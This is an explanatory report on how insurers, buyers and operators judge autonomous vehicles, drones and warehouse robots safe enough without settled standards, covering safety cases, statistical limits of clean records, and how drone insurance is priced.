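# How insurers and buyers decide that an autonomous system is safe enough without settled standards

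## Who has to say yes when there is no certificate

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include robotaxis, delivery drones, walking warehouse robots and some military drones. Companies and armed forces started using all of these before the rules for judging their safety were finished. Acceptance here means a decision by an insurer, buyer or operator to take on the risk of a system. Certification means a formal finding by an authorised body that a product meets a fixed standard. Much of the autonomous machinery now in use has been accepted without being certified.

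In passenger aviation, certification comes first. US law forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate in effect. Before approving an aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the design and the methods for showing that it complies with the regulations, conducts ground and flight tests, and evaluates the maintenance the aircraft will need. The FAA says this takes five to nine years for a new type of aircraft and three to five for an amended version of an existing one. It delegates some of the work to authorised people inside the manufacturers, but maintains that it has never let a company certify itself.

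Certification does not guarantee that an aircraft is safe. The FAA spent about five years certifying the Boeing 737 MAX and finished in March 2017; two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. But a certificate gives the airline, its insurer, the bank that finances the aircraft and the passengers one finding they can all rely on, so they do not each have to work out whether the aircraft is safe. Without a certificate, each of them has to form a view or rely on someone else's.

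### Machines that started work first

American cars have never had an equivalent of the aircraft certificate. The NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards, which cover a fairly small part of the vehicle and mostly assume a human driver. A robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every standard although none tests how its software drives, and most driverless deployments have taken that route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). A manufacturer that wants to leave out the controls can request an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, got the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration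 just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

US rules normally keep a drone within sight of its operator, so a delivery company that wants to fly further has had to persuade the FAA to permit it case by case. About 240 operators held such permission in August 2025, according to an industry estimate in Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, and two of them, Wing and Flytrex, were already delivering in shared airspace around Dallas. The general rule meant to replace these permissions, known as Part 108, was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

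The best-known case in warehouses is Digit, a two-legged robot from the Oregon company Agility Robotics. It works in nine customer facilities, including a Toyota plant in Canada, and has logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Earlier models had to stay behind physical barriers, but Agility designed the Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, to work near people without barriers.

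Armed forces approve their own equipment. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), applies from design and acquisition through testing to use in the field. According to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment unless it meets one of the directive's exemptions. These officials work for the organisation that wants the weapon, and no outside body has to agree.

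### What "without settled standards" covers

Some autonomous systems come into use before anyone has written a standard for them. BSI, Britain's national standards body, invited comments on a proposal to write one for balancing robots. The proposal, *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, recorded that the machines were already in use and that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had no such standard published or in development. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance, and the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around. This gap matters because the usual way to make an industrial machine safe in an emergency is to cut its power, which may make a balancing robot fall over.

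A draft standard can exist without binding anyone. By mid-2026, ISO's project on balancing robots had reached the committee draft stage. The draft covers only the robot itself, in workplaces closed to the public, and leaves fitting robots into a particular job to a separate document. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes the company as contributing to and leading projects in the groups writing the standard. Manufacturers commonly do this because they have most of the experience, but it means a buyer who holds Agility to the draft is relying partly on Agility's own idea of what is adequate.

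Self-driving cars have the opposite problem, because there are many methods for assessing their safety and none is compulsory. Some studies count crashes per mile and others count insurance claims. The Congressional Research Service found that the universities, institutes and developers running these studies have not agreed on a preferred method. According to the federal regulatory agenda, which the Office of Management and Budget publishes, there is "no uniform approach" to assessing these vehicles, and developers face a patchwork of state laws. The agenda scheduled a first request for public comment for October 2026. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective tests of driving behaviour in force before President Trump's term ends.

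International forums have not even agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. So the label may reflect how a force intends to use a weapon more than what the weapon can do, though it can determine whether senior officials have to review it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also include software that selects targets and directs force, which it describes as already fielded in Ukraine and Russia. Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

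### The law that applies anyway

Other laws still apply when there is no standard. Anyone who injures another person by failing to take reasonable care can owe damages for negligence. Under product liability law, manufacturers are answerable for defective products, in many US states without proof that anyone was careless. US employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, even if no specific rule covers the machine. Some states also require a permit for certain activities, such as carrying paying passengers in a driverless car.

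Regulators and courts use these powers. Claims Journal reported that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of cars and suspended its freeway service in 2026 after some of the cars drove through construction zones at speed. It also reported that Tesla had settled a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving its Full Self-Driving software. In September 2026 NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercab taxis in Austin. According to a Techdirt article hostile to Tesla, the company had deployed them without going through the exemption process that Zoox used.

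Much of this law applies after something has gone wrong, so it is a poor guide beforehand. A manufacturer knows that it will pay if a court finds the design defective, but it cannot know in advance what the court will find. That uncertainty is a large part of the risk an insurer or a buyer takes on.

### One deployment and its purchase

Suppose a logistics company wants ten two-legged robots to move bins in a rented warehouse. The company is the operator. If a robot falls on someone, the company faces an injured employee, a stopped site and probably an inspector. It will see every stumble and near miss on its own floor from the first day, but it knows almost nothing about what has happened at other companies' sites.

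The manufacturer knows far more, at least if it collects logs from every robot it has sold. It also stands to lose the most from a single fault, because the same software runs at all its customers' sites. But an indemnity (a promise to pay a customer's losses or legal liabilities) is only useful if the manufacturer has the money to honor it. Agility had revenue of about $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, according to Claims Journal, although it also had about $300 million in multiyear orders and a planned stock market listing. A customer that receives an indemnity from a company with finances like these will want to know which insurer or investor backs it.

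Buying starts with a requirement, a written statement of what the robots must do and in what conditions. The procurement officer, who runs the purchase, sends it to suppliers in a tender, or invitation to bid, then compares the bids and negotiates a contract with the winner. After delivery, the robots must pass an acceptance test on the actual site, based on measures set in the contract, before the buyer pays the balance.

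When there is a settled standard, a procurement officer can cite it in the requirement and reject any bid that does not comply. Otherwise, somebody has to specify how fast a robot may move near a person and what it should do when it starts to fall. The officer is badly placed to do that, because they will lose budget and reputation if the project fails and have mainly bids, prices and supplier-chosen references to go on.

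When there is no certificate, a safety engineer has to approve the system. The engineer can watch the robots at work in the warehouse and write the risk assessment, and can be blamed if someone gets hurt. But the engineer rarely gets to examine the software, and a two-week acceptance test can catch a robot that often drops bins but is unlikely to catch a fault that occurs once a year.

### How the insurance works

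The operator also needs insurance, and usually goes through a broker, who describes the robots to several insurers and brings back offers. The broker risks losing the client, or being sued for arranging the wrong cover. Brokers have a good idea of which insurers are nervous, but they learn about the robots mostly from the client's paperwork.

A liability policy pays for harm that the policyholder is legally responsible for causing to others. The price is the premium. The deductible is the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a $100,000 deductible and a $5 million limit, a $2 million claim costs the insurer $1.9 million. On a $7 million claim, the policyholder must also pay the last $2 million or so. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover, so even a policy with a large limit can pay nothing for a particular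 accident. Injured employees are mostly covered by a separate policy, workers' compensation, and in most US states they cannot sue their employer for an ordinary accident, but they can sue the robot's manufacturer.

In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price. If an underwriter expects a one in 100 chance each year of a $1 million loss, the expected annual loss is $10,000, and the premium has to exceed that to cover expenses, profit and the chance that the estimate is wrong. If the true chance is one in 20, the expected loss is $50,000, and a premium based on the first estimate is far too low. For an ordinary forklift, years of claims narrow the range of plausible estimates. Digit's 65,000 hours help less than they seem to, because the earlier models worked behind barriers and the underwriter now has to estimate the risk of the robot working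 beside a person.

Car insurers already face this problem. They traditionally base prices on a driver's record, but self-driving software has no stable record because manufacturers change it by remote update. Axios' *Insurers weigh who to blame when a self-driving car crashes* also reports that carmakers control the vehicle logs, which makes it hard for insurers to investigate claims or set prices. The insurer can lose up to the limit on each claim, and may have to price the policy without the best evidence about the vehicle.

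Most such policies last a year, which protects the insurer because it can raise the premium, add an exclusion or decline to continue at renewal. An operator with a three-year robot contract and a one-year policy therefore needs the insurer's consent three times.

Behind the insurer there is often a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. It will probably never hear of this particular warehouse. It sees how many policies the insurer has in total, in which industries, and with what limits. It worries about accumulation risk, the chance that one cause, such as a bad software update sent to every robot on the same night, produces losses for many policyholders at once.

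### Consent from people outside the deal

The site owner and any lender that financed the robots may also have a veto, for reasons that have little to do with robotics. The owner could lose the building or be sued, and the lease may forbid new machinery without permission. The lender could lose the unpaid balance if the operator fails and nobody wants to buy the robots second-hand. Both typically ask for proof of insurance and receive a short document that lists the policy's dates and limits but includes little or nothing about how the robot behaves. They are therefore relying on the insurer to have examined the robot closely, which it may not have done.

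Some autonomous systems need approval from a permitting body. A drone operator needs the FAA's approval and a robotaxi company may need a state agency's, but an indoor robot may be subject only to ordinary building and fire rules. Officials risk public blame for a death or for holding up a useful service. They see what the applicant files and what the law requires it to report. NHTSA, for instance, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which automated driving was in use within the previous 30 seconds.

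How much each party's approval matters depends on whether the operator can proceed without it. Vehicles with automated systems must still carry the minimum insurance that states require of other cars, so if every insurer refused, a small operator could be kept off the road, while a very large one may be able to cover its own losses. The Pentagon doesn't need an insurer's approval to field a drone. The worker who will stand next to a robot has more to lose than anyone else involved, but the operator may not need that worker's approval.

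When no certificate establishes that a system is safe enough, the decision depends mainly on underwriting, contract terms and pilot deployments. In underwriting, insurers price the risk or decline to cover it. Through contract terms, buyers and sellers agree in advance how to divide losses. Pilot deployments put the system into real use on a limited scale, which provides evidence for deciding whether to expand. Insurers, companies and governments are now applying all three to advanced AI, which also lacks a settled safety standard. A gatekeeper is any party that can block a deployment by withholding consent, insurance, purchases or services, and it is still unclear who will have that power over advanced AI in practice.

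## What evidence can stand in for a certificate

When no certificate is available, an insurer or buyer can ask for a file of evidence instead. The applicant, usually the manufacturer or operator, assembles the file, and an underwriter, safety engineer or outside consultant checks it. Drone operators in many countries can use a method called SORA to work out how much evidence a flight needs, but most other applicants have to agree with the reviewer on what the file should contain.

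Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh developer of driverless trucks, has made much of this material public. Its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) came out shortly before the company's trucks began commercial trips without a driver in May 2025.

### What goes into the file

The file should start with the intended use and the operating conditions (the places, times, weather and tasks that the approval covers), because the rest of the evidence applies only to them. Aurora's first driverless route, for example, linked a terminal south of Dallas with one north of Houston. The trucks could travel at up to 75 mph and in sustained winds of up to 25 mph.

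A reviewer has to read these descriptions closely. Aurora's list of conditions includes light to medium rain, but it combines conditions for the launch with those the company hoped to add during the rest of 2025. A later page lists bad weather as a planned addition. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported late that year that Aurora was still testing its driverless trucks for rain and expected to finish with a January 2026 software release. An insurer who skimmed the list could have thought it was insuring trucks that were ready for rain.

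Aurora sorts driving situations by whether its engineers know about them and whether its trucks can handle them. Ice is a known hazard that the trucks cannot handle, so Aurora keeps them off icy roads. Hazards that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Aurora gives the example of a developer who never considered that a truck might carry windmill blades, so the software fails to track the load properly. (Aurora says its own software has met such loads and copes with them.) Engineers look for gaps like this by brainstorming, studying crashes and testing, but they cannot know how many remain. A reviewer can at least ask which hazards the applicant has added since testing began, because an applicant that has added none is probably not looking for them.

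For each hazard, the file should name a safeguard and the test that shows it works. Aurora's trucks have backup steering, braking, power and computing, and after a serious fault the software is meant to move the truck out of traffic. Remote staff can send it suggestions but cannot drive it. Backups help most when they fail independently. If each of two braking systems has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a trip, and the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing both is one in a million. If one software bug can disable both, the chance may be close to one in 1,000. Aurora describes the risk of its backups failing together as "very small", and a reviewer would want to see the analysis behind that claim.

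Test results come from simulation, closed tracks and public roads. Aurora uses tracks for events that are rare on highways and too dangerous to stage there, such as a person lying in the road. The field record covers hours or miles of real use, crashes, near misses and times when the system stopped or needed help. For cars, insurers' claims data can add to this record. Aurora also monitors the rate of hard braking. A single hard stop may have prevented a crash, but a rising rate suggests that something has changed.

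The file should also list who maintains the machines and who can stop them. Aurora inspects its trucks before and after each trip, and any employee can report a problem that might justify grounding the fleet. The company buying ten warehouse robots would want to know who replaces a worn joint, and whether the manufacturer will warn it about a fault found at another customer's site.

Finally, the applicant needs a plan for changes and incidents. Aurora keeps track of which software version runs on which hardware. After a crash, an Aurora truck is meant to immobilise itself and flash amber lights to signal that emergency crews can approach, while a data logger records what happened. An insurer should ask whether it will get that data.

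### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The use and conditions matter because even a large amount of evidence can be irrelevant to them. Ten thousand successful tests on dry roads, for example, don't help decide whether a truck can drive in rain. Safety cases are older than driverless vehicles, and *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) traces them through British defence and railway rules, among others.

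In the warehouse robot example, the applicant begins with a claim, perhaps that the robot will not injure anyone walking past it. Nobody can test that directly, so the applicant divides it into narrower claims: the robot detects a person three metres away in the warehouse's lighting, stops within one metre, and stays upright while stopping. The applicant then gives an argument for why the main claim follows from the narrower ones, and evidence for the narrower ones, such as test reports and design analyses.

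The reviewer then tries to rebut the main claim by looking for ways it could be false even though all the evidence is accurate. Someone might be crouching behind a pallet, or the robot might stop in time but drop its bin on the person's foot. The applicant can answer with new evidence, change the robot or narrow the operating conditions. Otherwise, somebody has to accept the remaining risk. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) lists several notations for writing this down, including eliminative argumentation, in which the writer records each doubt about a claim and tries to remove it.

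The main standard for judging such a case for a driverless vehicle is UL 4600, published as UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). UL, an American safety standards organisation, developed it with Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at the consultancy Edge Case Research. UL 4600 applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, and the 2023 edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

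UL 4600 gives criteria for the safety argument and long lists of matters for the applicant to consider, whereas a traditional product standard might set a maximum stopping distance. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add to the lists. Meeting the standard is therefore weaker evidence than passing a fixed test, although it covers far more safety issues.

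UL 4600 also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Under the standard, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk meets the definition of "acceptable" in its own safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this leaves the author of the safety case to define "safe". Two companies could both follow the standard and accept quite different numbers of deaths. An underwriter should read the case's definition first and decide whether to agree with it.

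### The case for Aurora's trucks

Aurora claims that its vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads" and supports this with five other claims. Three are that the vehicles are acceptably safe in normal operation, when something breaks, and in case of foreseeable misuse or unavoidable events. The other two are that the company evaluates and corrects the safety problems it finds, and that it is trustworthy.

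Aurora divides its broad safety claims into hundreds of narrower ones. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 for driving with an operator behind the wheel and almost 500 for driving without one. One claim is that Aurora measures and analyses safety indicators and uses them to monitor safety. Aurora might support that claim with test results or audits. A team inside the company gathers the evidence for each claim, and Aurora then assesses whether it is good enough. A board of senior executives can approve the operation, restrict it or postpone it. If the truck fails a test, the board can also decide to accept the risk.

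Aurora has published only the top four levels of claims in its safety argument, in a version dated January 2023, and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that the published argument comes without evidence. Outsiders can judge whether these are the right claims to prove, but they would need the evidence to check whether Aurora has proved them.

Aurora hired TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, which spent two months in 2024 auditing how Aurora manages safety. TÜV SÜD read documents and interviewed the chief executive and randomly chosen employees. The audit did not test how well the trucks drive.

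In 2026 Edge Case, the consultancy where Koopman had worked on UL 4600, spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case. It examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that it chose, and compared the work with UL 4600 and other standards. It concluded that the case was well structured, followed industry best practice and was kept up to date. The review is much stronger evidence than Aurora's own assurance, because Edge Case picked the sample and had broad access to staff and systems. But Aurora paid for the review, and its chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no role in selecting projects or influencing reports. Its announcement doesn't give the sample size or describe any weaknesses it found, so an insurer relying on the review should ask for the full report.

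Aurora has since had to repeat some of the work for a new truck and new hardware. It completed that safety case process before launching its second-generation fleet in the summer of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. Its trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June. In late July it had 25 trucks operating and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year. In August, Aurora and its rival Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The Teamsters union had sued a few days earlier to have the state's rules repealed.

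Paccar, an important Aurora partner that makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, still wants a person in the cab. It asked for observers a couple of weeks after the 2025 launch, and in July 2026 its chief executive said it did not plan to remove them yet, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora's completed safety case did not oblige Paccar to drop the observers. Paccar's refusal did not stop Aurora, which bought trucks from another manufacturer for its second-generation fleet and had a contractor modify them.

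Kodiak's safety case for long-haul trucks was 93% complete in September 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). That figure measures progress through the company's own list of work. It is weak evidence of how safe the trucks are, since the last 7% may include the hardest claims to support.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot has worked for n hours without a failure. How high could its failure rate still be? If the chance of failure in any hour is always p, and one hour does not affect the next, the chance of n clean hours is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

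(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it too, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* starts from the same equation to work out what a small trial with no adverse events can rule out.

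Excluding a failure rate above one in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without a failure, because the upper bound on the rate after n failure-free hours is 3/n. Ten robots working 16 hours a day would need a little over six months. If one failure occurs along the way, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the robots need about 47,000 hours in total.

A robot that fails once every 30,000 hours on average is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of passing this test by running for 30,000 hours without a failure. A buyer who insists on a clean record will therefore turn away some robots that are safe enough.

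For rare harms, the test mileage needed becomes impractical. It would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, which reported on RAND Corporation research. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's paper on that research, concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Aurora's 440,000 miles are about 1/600 of that distance. Even if they included no serious crashes, they would rule out only serious-crash rates above about one per 147,000 miles.

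A reviewer who already has good grounds for confidence can accept a shorter record. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure before the trial that the robot almost never fails, and fears that otherwise it fails once in 10,000 hours. By Bayes' rule, the engineer needs about 7,500 hours without a failure to be 95% sure. An engineer who starts at 50% needs more than 29,000. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reports a similar reduction for cars, from 275 million miles to 69 million.

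So a lot depends on where the 90% came from. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests looking at what share of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. For a new kind of robot, there may be hardly any such history. A vendor who asks for this kind of credit should have to show the earlier systems and what became of them.

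The rule of three also assumes a constant failure rate, but machines wear out. Thirty robots that each work 1,000 hours will log 30,000 hours without a failure even if every one of them has a joint that will break at 5,000 hours. Operating conditions have to stay the same as well. If Digit had caused no injuries in its 65,000 hours, the rule would exclude an injury rate above about one in 22,000 hours, but only for work behind barriers.

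A software update can invalidate the assumption. The new version may fix one fault and introduce another, so strictly the count of hours goes back to zero. In practice, a reviewer may count some of the earlier hours if the change is small and the applicant has repeated the relevant tests. The reviewer then has to judge how similar the two versions are, because the rule of three does not measure this.

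A clean record is also weak evidence if nobody was checking for failures. When a medical study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a warehouse logs injuries but not falls, an insurer can't tell from its clean record how often the robots fall over.

### What the other evidence adds

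Because a field record builds up slowly, applicants also rely on standards written for older products. Aurora uses two from the car industry. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers the limits of a system working as designed. A company can use them to show that it engineered its brakes and sensors carefully. But *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) calls them insufficient for highly automated driving, and a truck that meets both can still make bad decisions in traffic.

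Simulation is the only practical way to try thousands of dangerous situations, and engineers can repeat them after every update. Aurora examined fatal crashes involving heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, its software could have been driving the vehicle that started the collision, and Aurora reported that in simulation the software prevented all 29. This is decent evidence that the software avoids some deadly human mistakes, but it cannot reveal mistakes that only software would make, because people caused every crash in the sample. Aurora also used its own simulator, which a reviewer could check by asking the company to predict the results of some track tests before running them.

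The value of an outside assessment depends mainly on what the assessor examined. When TÜV SÜD audited Waymo (2025), it looked at how the company manages its safety case, from writing claims to identifying evidence. A good result shows that Waymo follows a sensible method, not that its cars drive safely. An assessor who inspects a robot at the customer's site learns more about that installation, but probably less about the software.

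The maker's own declaration is the weakest evidence, since the company chooses what to include and nobody has to check it. For example, *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026), from the driverless car developer Motional, is meant to explain the company's approach to the public and policymakers. Such documents are still worth reading because they commit the company to a public description of its product, which a buyer can compare with the machine on offer and may be able to write into the contract.

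Of these kinds of evidence, only the field record comes from the real system doing real work. For frequent problems, such as dropped bins, a few weeks of field data can outweigh everything else in the file. For a rare event such as a fatal crash, the reviewer has to rely mostly on the hazard analysis, the simulations, and tests of the safeguards.

### How a file goes wrong

A file can be accurate but not cover the conditions in which the customer will use the system. Suppose the robot maker tested on flat, dry concrete with trained staff nearby, but the customer's warehouse has a ramp, a wet loading dock and visiting drivers. The safety engineer can catch this by walking round the site with the list of operating conditions. It also helps to know how the maker enforces the limits. Aurora's software blocks autonomous driving outside the approved conditions, which is more reliable than a warning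 in a manual.

Vendors can also mislead a reviewer by choosing which test results to report. If ten vendors' robots all fail once in 10,000 hours on average, each vendor has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 hours without a failure, and there is a 40% chance that at least one will. That vendor will advertise its record, and the buyer may never hear about the other nine. A single vendor can get the same effect by reporting only the best stretch of a longer record. The reviewer should therefore set the length of the test and the definition of a failure before testing starts, and ask for every result, including those from abandoned trials.

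Evidence from an old version is easier to detect. The reviewer can compare the version number on each test report with the version the vendor will deliver, then ask what changed in between and which tests the vendor repeated. If the reports have no version numbers, the reviewer cannot tell whether they apply.

The last problem is that often nobody has the job of finding evidence against the system. Aurora assigns each claim to a team that must produce evidence to support it. This is an efficient way to complete a safety case, but it gives the team a reason to look only for supporting evidence and stop when it has enough. Aurora does assess the evidence afterwards, lets staff report concerns without punishment, and meets monthly with a board of outside advisers. A stronger arrangement would give a particular person access to the logs, time to look for near misses and false assumptions, and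 the power to delay approval. Even an underwriter with only a day to spend on the file can ask who had that job and what they found, since a search that found nothing over several years of development was probably not serious.

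## Insuring drones with little loss history

Underwriters normally start from past claims, and the first drone insurers had hardly any. In 2018 an association of London insurers complained about the lack of information on drone use and claims, according to Insurance Journal's *General Liability Underwriters to Play Vital Role in Drone Insurance* (2018). Allianz, an early seller of drone cover, warned that future incidents could lead to multi-million-pound claims. Insurers still sold the policies, using methods that would also work for the ten warehouse robots.

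### What the underwriter asks

Insurers rely mainly on the application form, since the premium on a small drone won't cover the cost of visiting the operator. One Underwriting's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Insurance Proposal Form*, used in Australia for insurance from the Lloyd's of London market, requires each drone's model, weight, value and expected flying hours for the next year. Applicants must also state whether the drone will fly beyond the pilot's line of sight and what share of its time will go to each use. The form lists surveying and photography as standard uses, and power line inspection, crop spraying and flying at festivals as special ones. Applicants also give each pilot's hours and any accidents in the past five years.

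A falling drone mainly endangers the people underneath, so underwriters want to know where it will fly. Global Aerospace, a large aviation insurer, asks applicants in its *Application for Hull and Liability Insurance Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2015) what percentage of their flying will be over urban, industrial or rural land. It also asks who maintains the drone, whether the operator has a manual of standard procedures, and whether another insurer has ever turned the applicant down.

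The applicant supplies all these answers, and an underwriter can easily check only a few of them. Flight logs are harder to embellish, and they can show, for example, that a pilot often lands with a nearly empty battery. SkyWatch, which sells monthly and per-flight cover through an app, uses data from the drones to assess risk, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Drone insurance start-up SkyWatch.AI launches in UK with policies written by Chaucer*.

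Insurers took many of their questions and terms from crewed aviation. The 2015 form includes a question about what class of medical certificate the pilot holds, if any. By 2015 the European Union already applied the minimum liability cover in its civil aviation rules to drones over 20 kg, according to Fortune (2015).

Some of the borrowed terms don't fit small drones. A specimen policy attached to Global Aerospace's *Claims Service* (2017) covers one small drone for a year from January 2025. It includes terms for spreading foam on a runway and for ending a search once there are clearly no survivors, both with a limit of zero. More importantly, its standard wording covers only drones that a civil aviation authority has certified. Few small drones are certified, so an added clause deletes the requirement.

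### Pricing from other operators' claims

Suppose a drone operator has flown 1,000 hours without a claim. By the rule of three, the operator's true claim rate could still be anywhere from zero to about three per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence, which is too wide a range to set a price. The underwriter can combine the operator's record with those of similar operators, a method called credibility weighting.

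The comparison class has 2 claims per 1,000 hours. The underwriter decides that this figure deserves as much weight as 5,000 hours of the applicant's own flying, which at that rate would include 10 claims. Adding the applicant's actual record gives:

(10 + 0) / (5,000 + 1,000) = 1.67 claims per 1,000 hours

If a claim costs $3,000 on average and the operator flies 1,000 hours a year, the expected annual loss is $5,000. To leave room for expenses and profit, the insurer might aim to spend 60% of the premium on claims, a percentage called its target loss ratio. The premium is then $5,000 / 0.6, or about $8,300.

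The 5,000-hour weight depends on how much operators in the class differ from each other. If they are much alike, the applicant's clean record is probably luck, and the class should get more weight. If some are far safer than others, a clean record is better evidence that the applicant is one of the safer ones. In the standard model, a weight of 5,000 hours means that operators' true claim rates have a standard deviation of about 0.6 per 1,000 hours around the average of 2. An established insurer can estimate this spread from its own claims, but an insurer entering a new market has to rely mostly on judgment.

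The table changes one assumption at a time. The premium is always for 1,000 hours of flying.

| Assumption | Claims per 1,000 hours | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 1.67 | $8,300 |
| Applicant has had one claim | 1.83 | $9,200 |
| Applicant has 10,000 hours without a claim | 0.67 | $3,300 |
| Class has the weight of only 1,000 hours | 1.00 | $5,000 |
| Class has 4 claims per 1,000 hours | 3.33 | $16,700 |

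An underwriter could put a drone that inspects power lines out of its pilot's sight in a class with photography drones or with the helicopters that do the same inspections. Choosing the wrong class can double the price, and 1,000 hours of the applicant's own flying do little to correct the mistake. The underwriter should be able to explain the choice, and an operator who thinks a quote is too high should ask about the class first.

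The calculation also leaves out rare disasters, because an average of $3,000 mostly reflects broken drones. A one in 10,000 chance each year of a $5 million injury claim would add $500 to the expected loss, while a one in 1,000 chance would add $5,000 and double it. Insurers cannot tell which estimate is right from a few years of claims in a small market.

### Limiting the loss

A policy limit makes that uncertainty less important to the insurer. With a limit of $1 million, the two estimates add only $100 and $1,000 to the insurer's expected loss. The operator bears the other $4 million, or the injured person does if the operator cannot pay.

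The specimen policy has a $1 million limit and costs $811. It also covers damage to the drone, a DJI Mavic 2 valued at $1,500, with a 10% deductible. Paying one claim at the full limit would take the premiums from more than 1,200 such policies. Three insurance companies share the risk, and the largest takes 69% of it.

Policy conditions keep the drone close to the risk that the underwriter priced. The specimen policy doesn't apply in flight unless the pilot has the right licence. Premier Group's *Drone / Unmanned Aircraft Systems' (UAS/RPAS) Application* (2023), a Canadian form, makes cover conditional on having a government permit or strictly complying with the flying rules, maintaining the drone to the manufacturer's guidelines, and keeping a maintenance log. These conditions cost the insurer little because it can wait until there is a claim to check them. An operator that has lost its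 log may not find out until then that it had no cover.

Insurers use exclusions to avoid covering losses they can't estimate or don't want. The specimen's standard wording excludes injuries from releasing a load in flight, unless the drone crashes or has a recorded emergency, so a company that drops parcels would need different terms. A drone that strays into an airport can also cause large financial losses without damaging anything. The *Insurance Checklist* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, warns that a policy may exclude purely financial losses, such as those from interrupted air traffic.

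Short policy periods let the insurer reconsider its price or withdraw cover. The specimen policy lasts a year, but the insurer can cancel it with 30 days' notice. SiliconANGLE's *Flock raises $3M in seed funding for its data-driven drone insurance platform* (2018) reports that Flock, a London start-up, sold cover for as little as one hour. Flock could charge more for a flight over a crowded street than for one over a field, and it was never committed to a price for long. However, a short policy does not reduce the cost of a crash that happens while the policy is in force.

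In Standen's *We have questions*, Chris Proudlove, an underwriting executive at Global Aerospace, said insurers often require higher standards than regulators for things like minimum pilot experience. He was discussing electric air taxis, where one crash could injure several passengers, so an insurer has good reason to examine the operator closely. The specimen policy for a $1,500 drone requires only the appropriate licence, so its insurer relies mostly on the regulator.

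The specimen policy also lets the insurer audit the operator's records and inspect its operations. But the insurer states in the contract, "We do not make safety inspections", and says that any inspection relates only to insurability and price.

### What the claims have shown

Major drone accidents have been rare so far. PwC's *UK drone regulations and net risk* (2025) gathered the views of several specialists. Moonrock, a British drone insurance firm, said it had seen fewer major claims than expected in ten years of writing policies. Global Aerospace attributed recent lower losses to better technology and training rather than regulation. Moonrock said it uses broadly the same underwriting criteria in every country, but rates liability differently in the United States because people there sue more readily.

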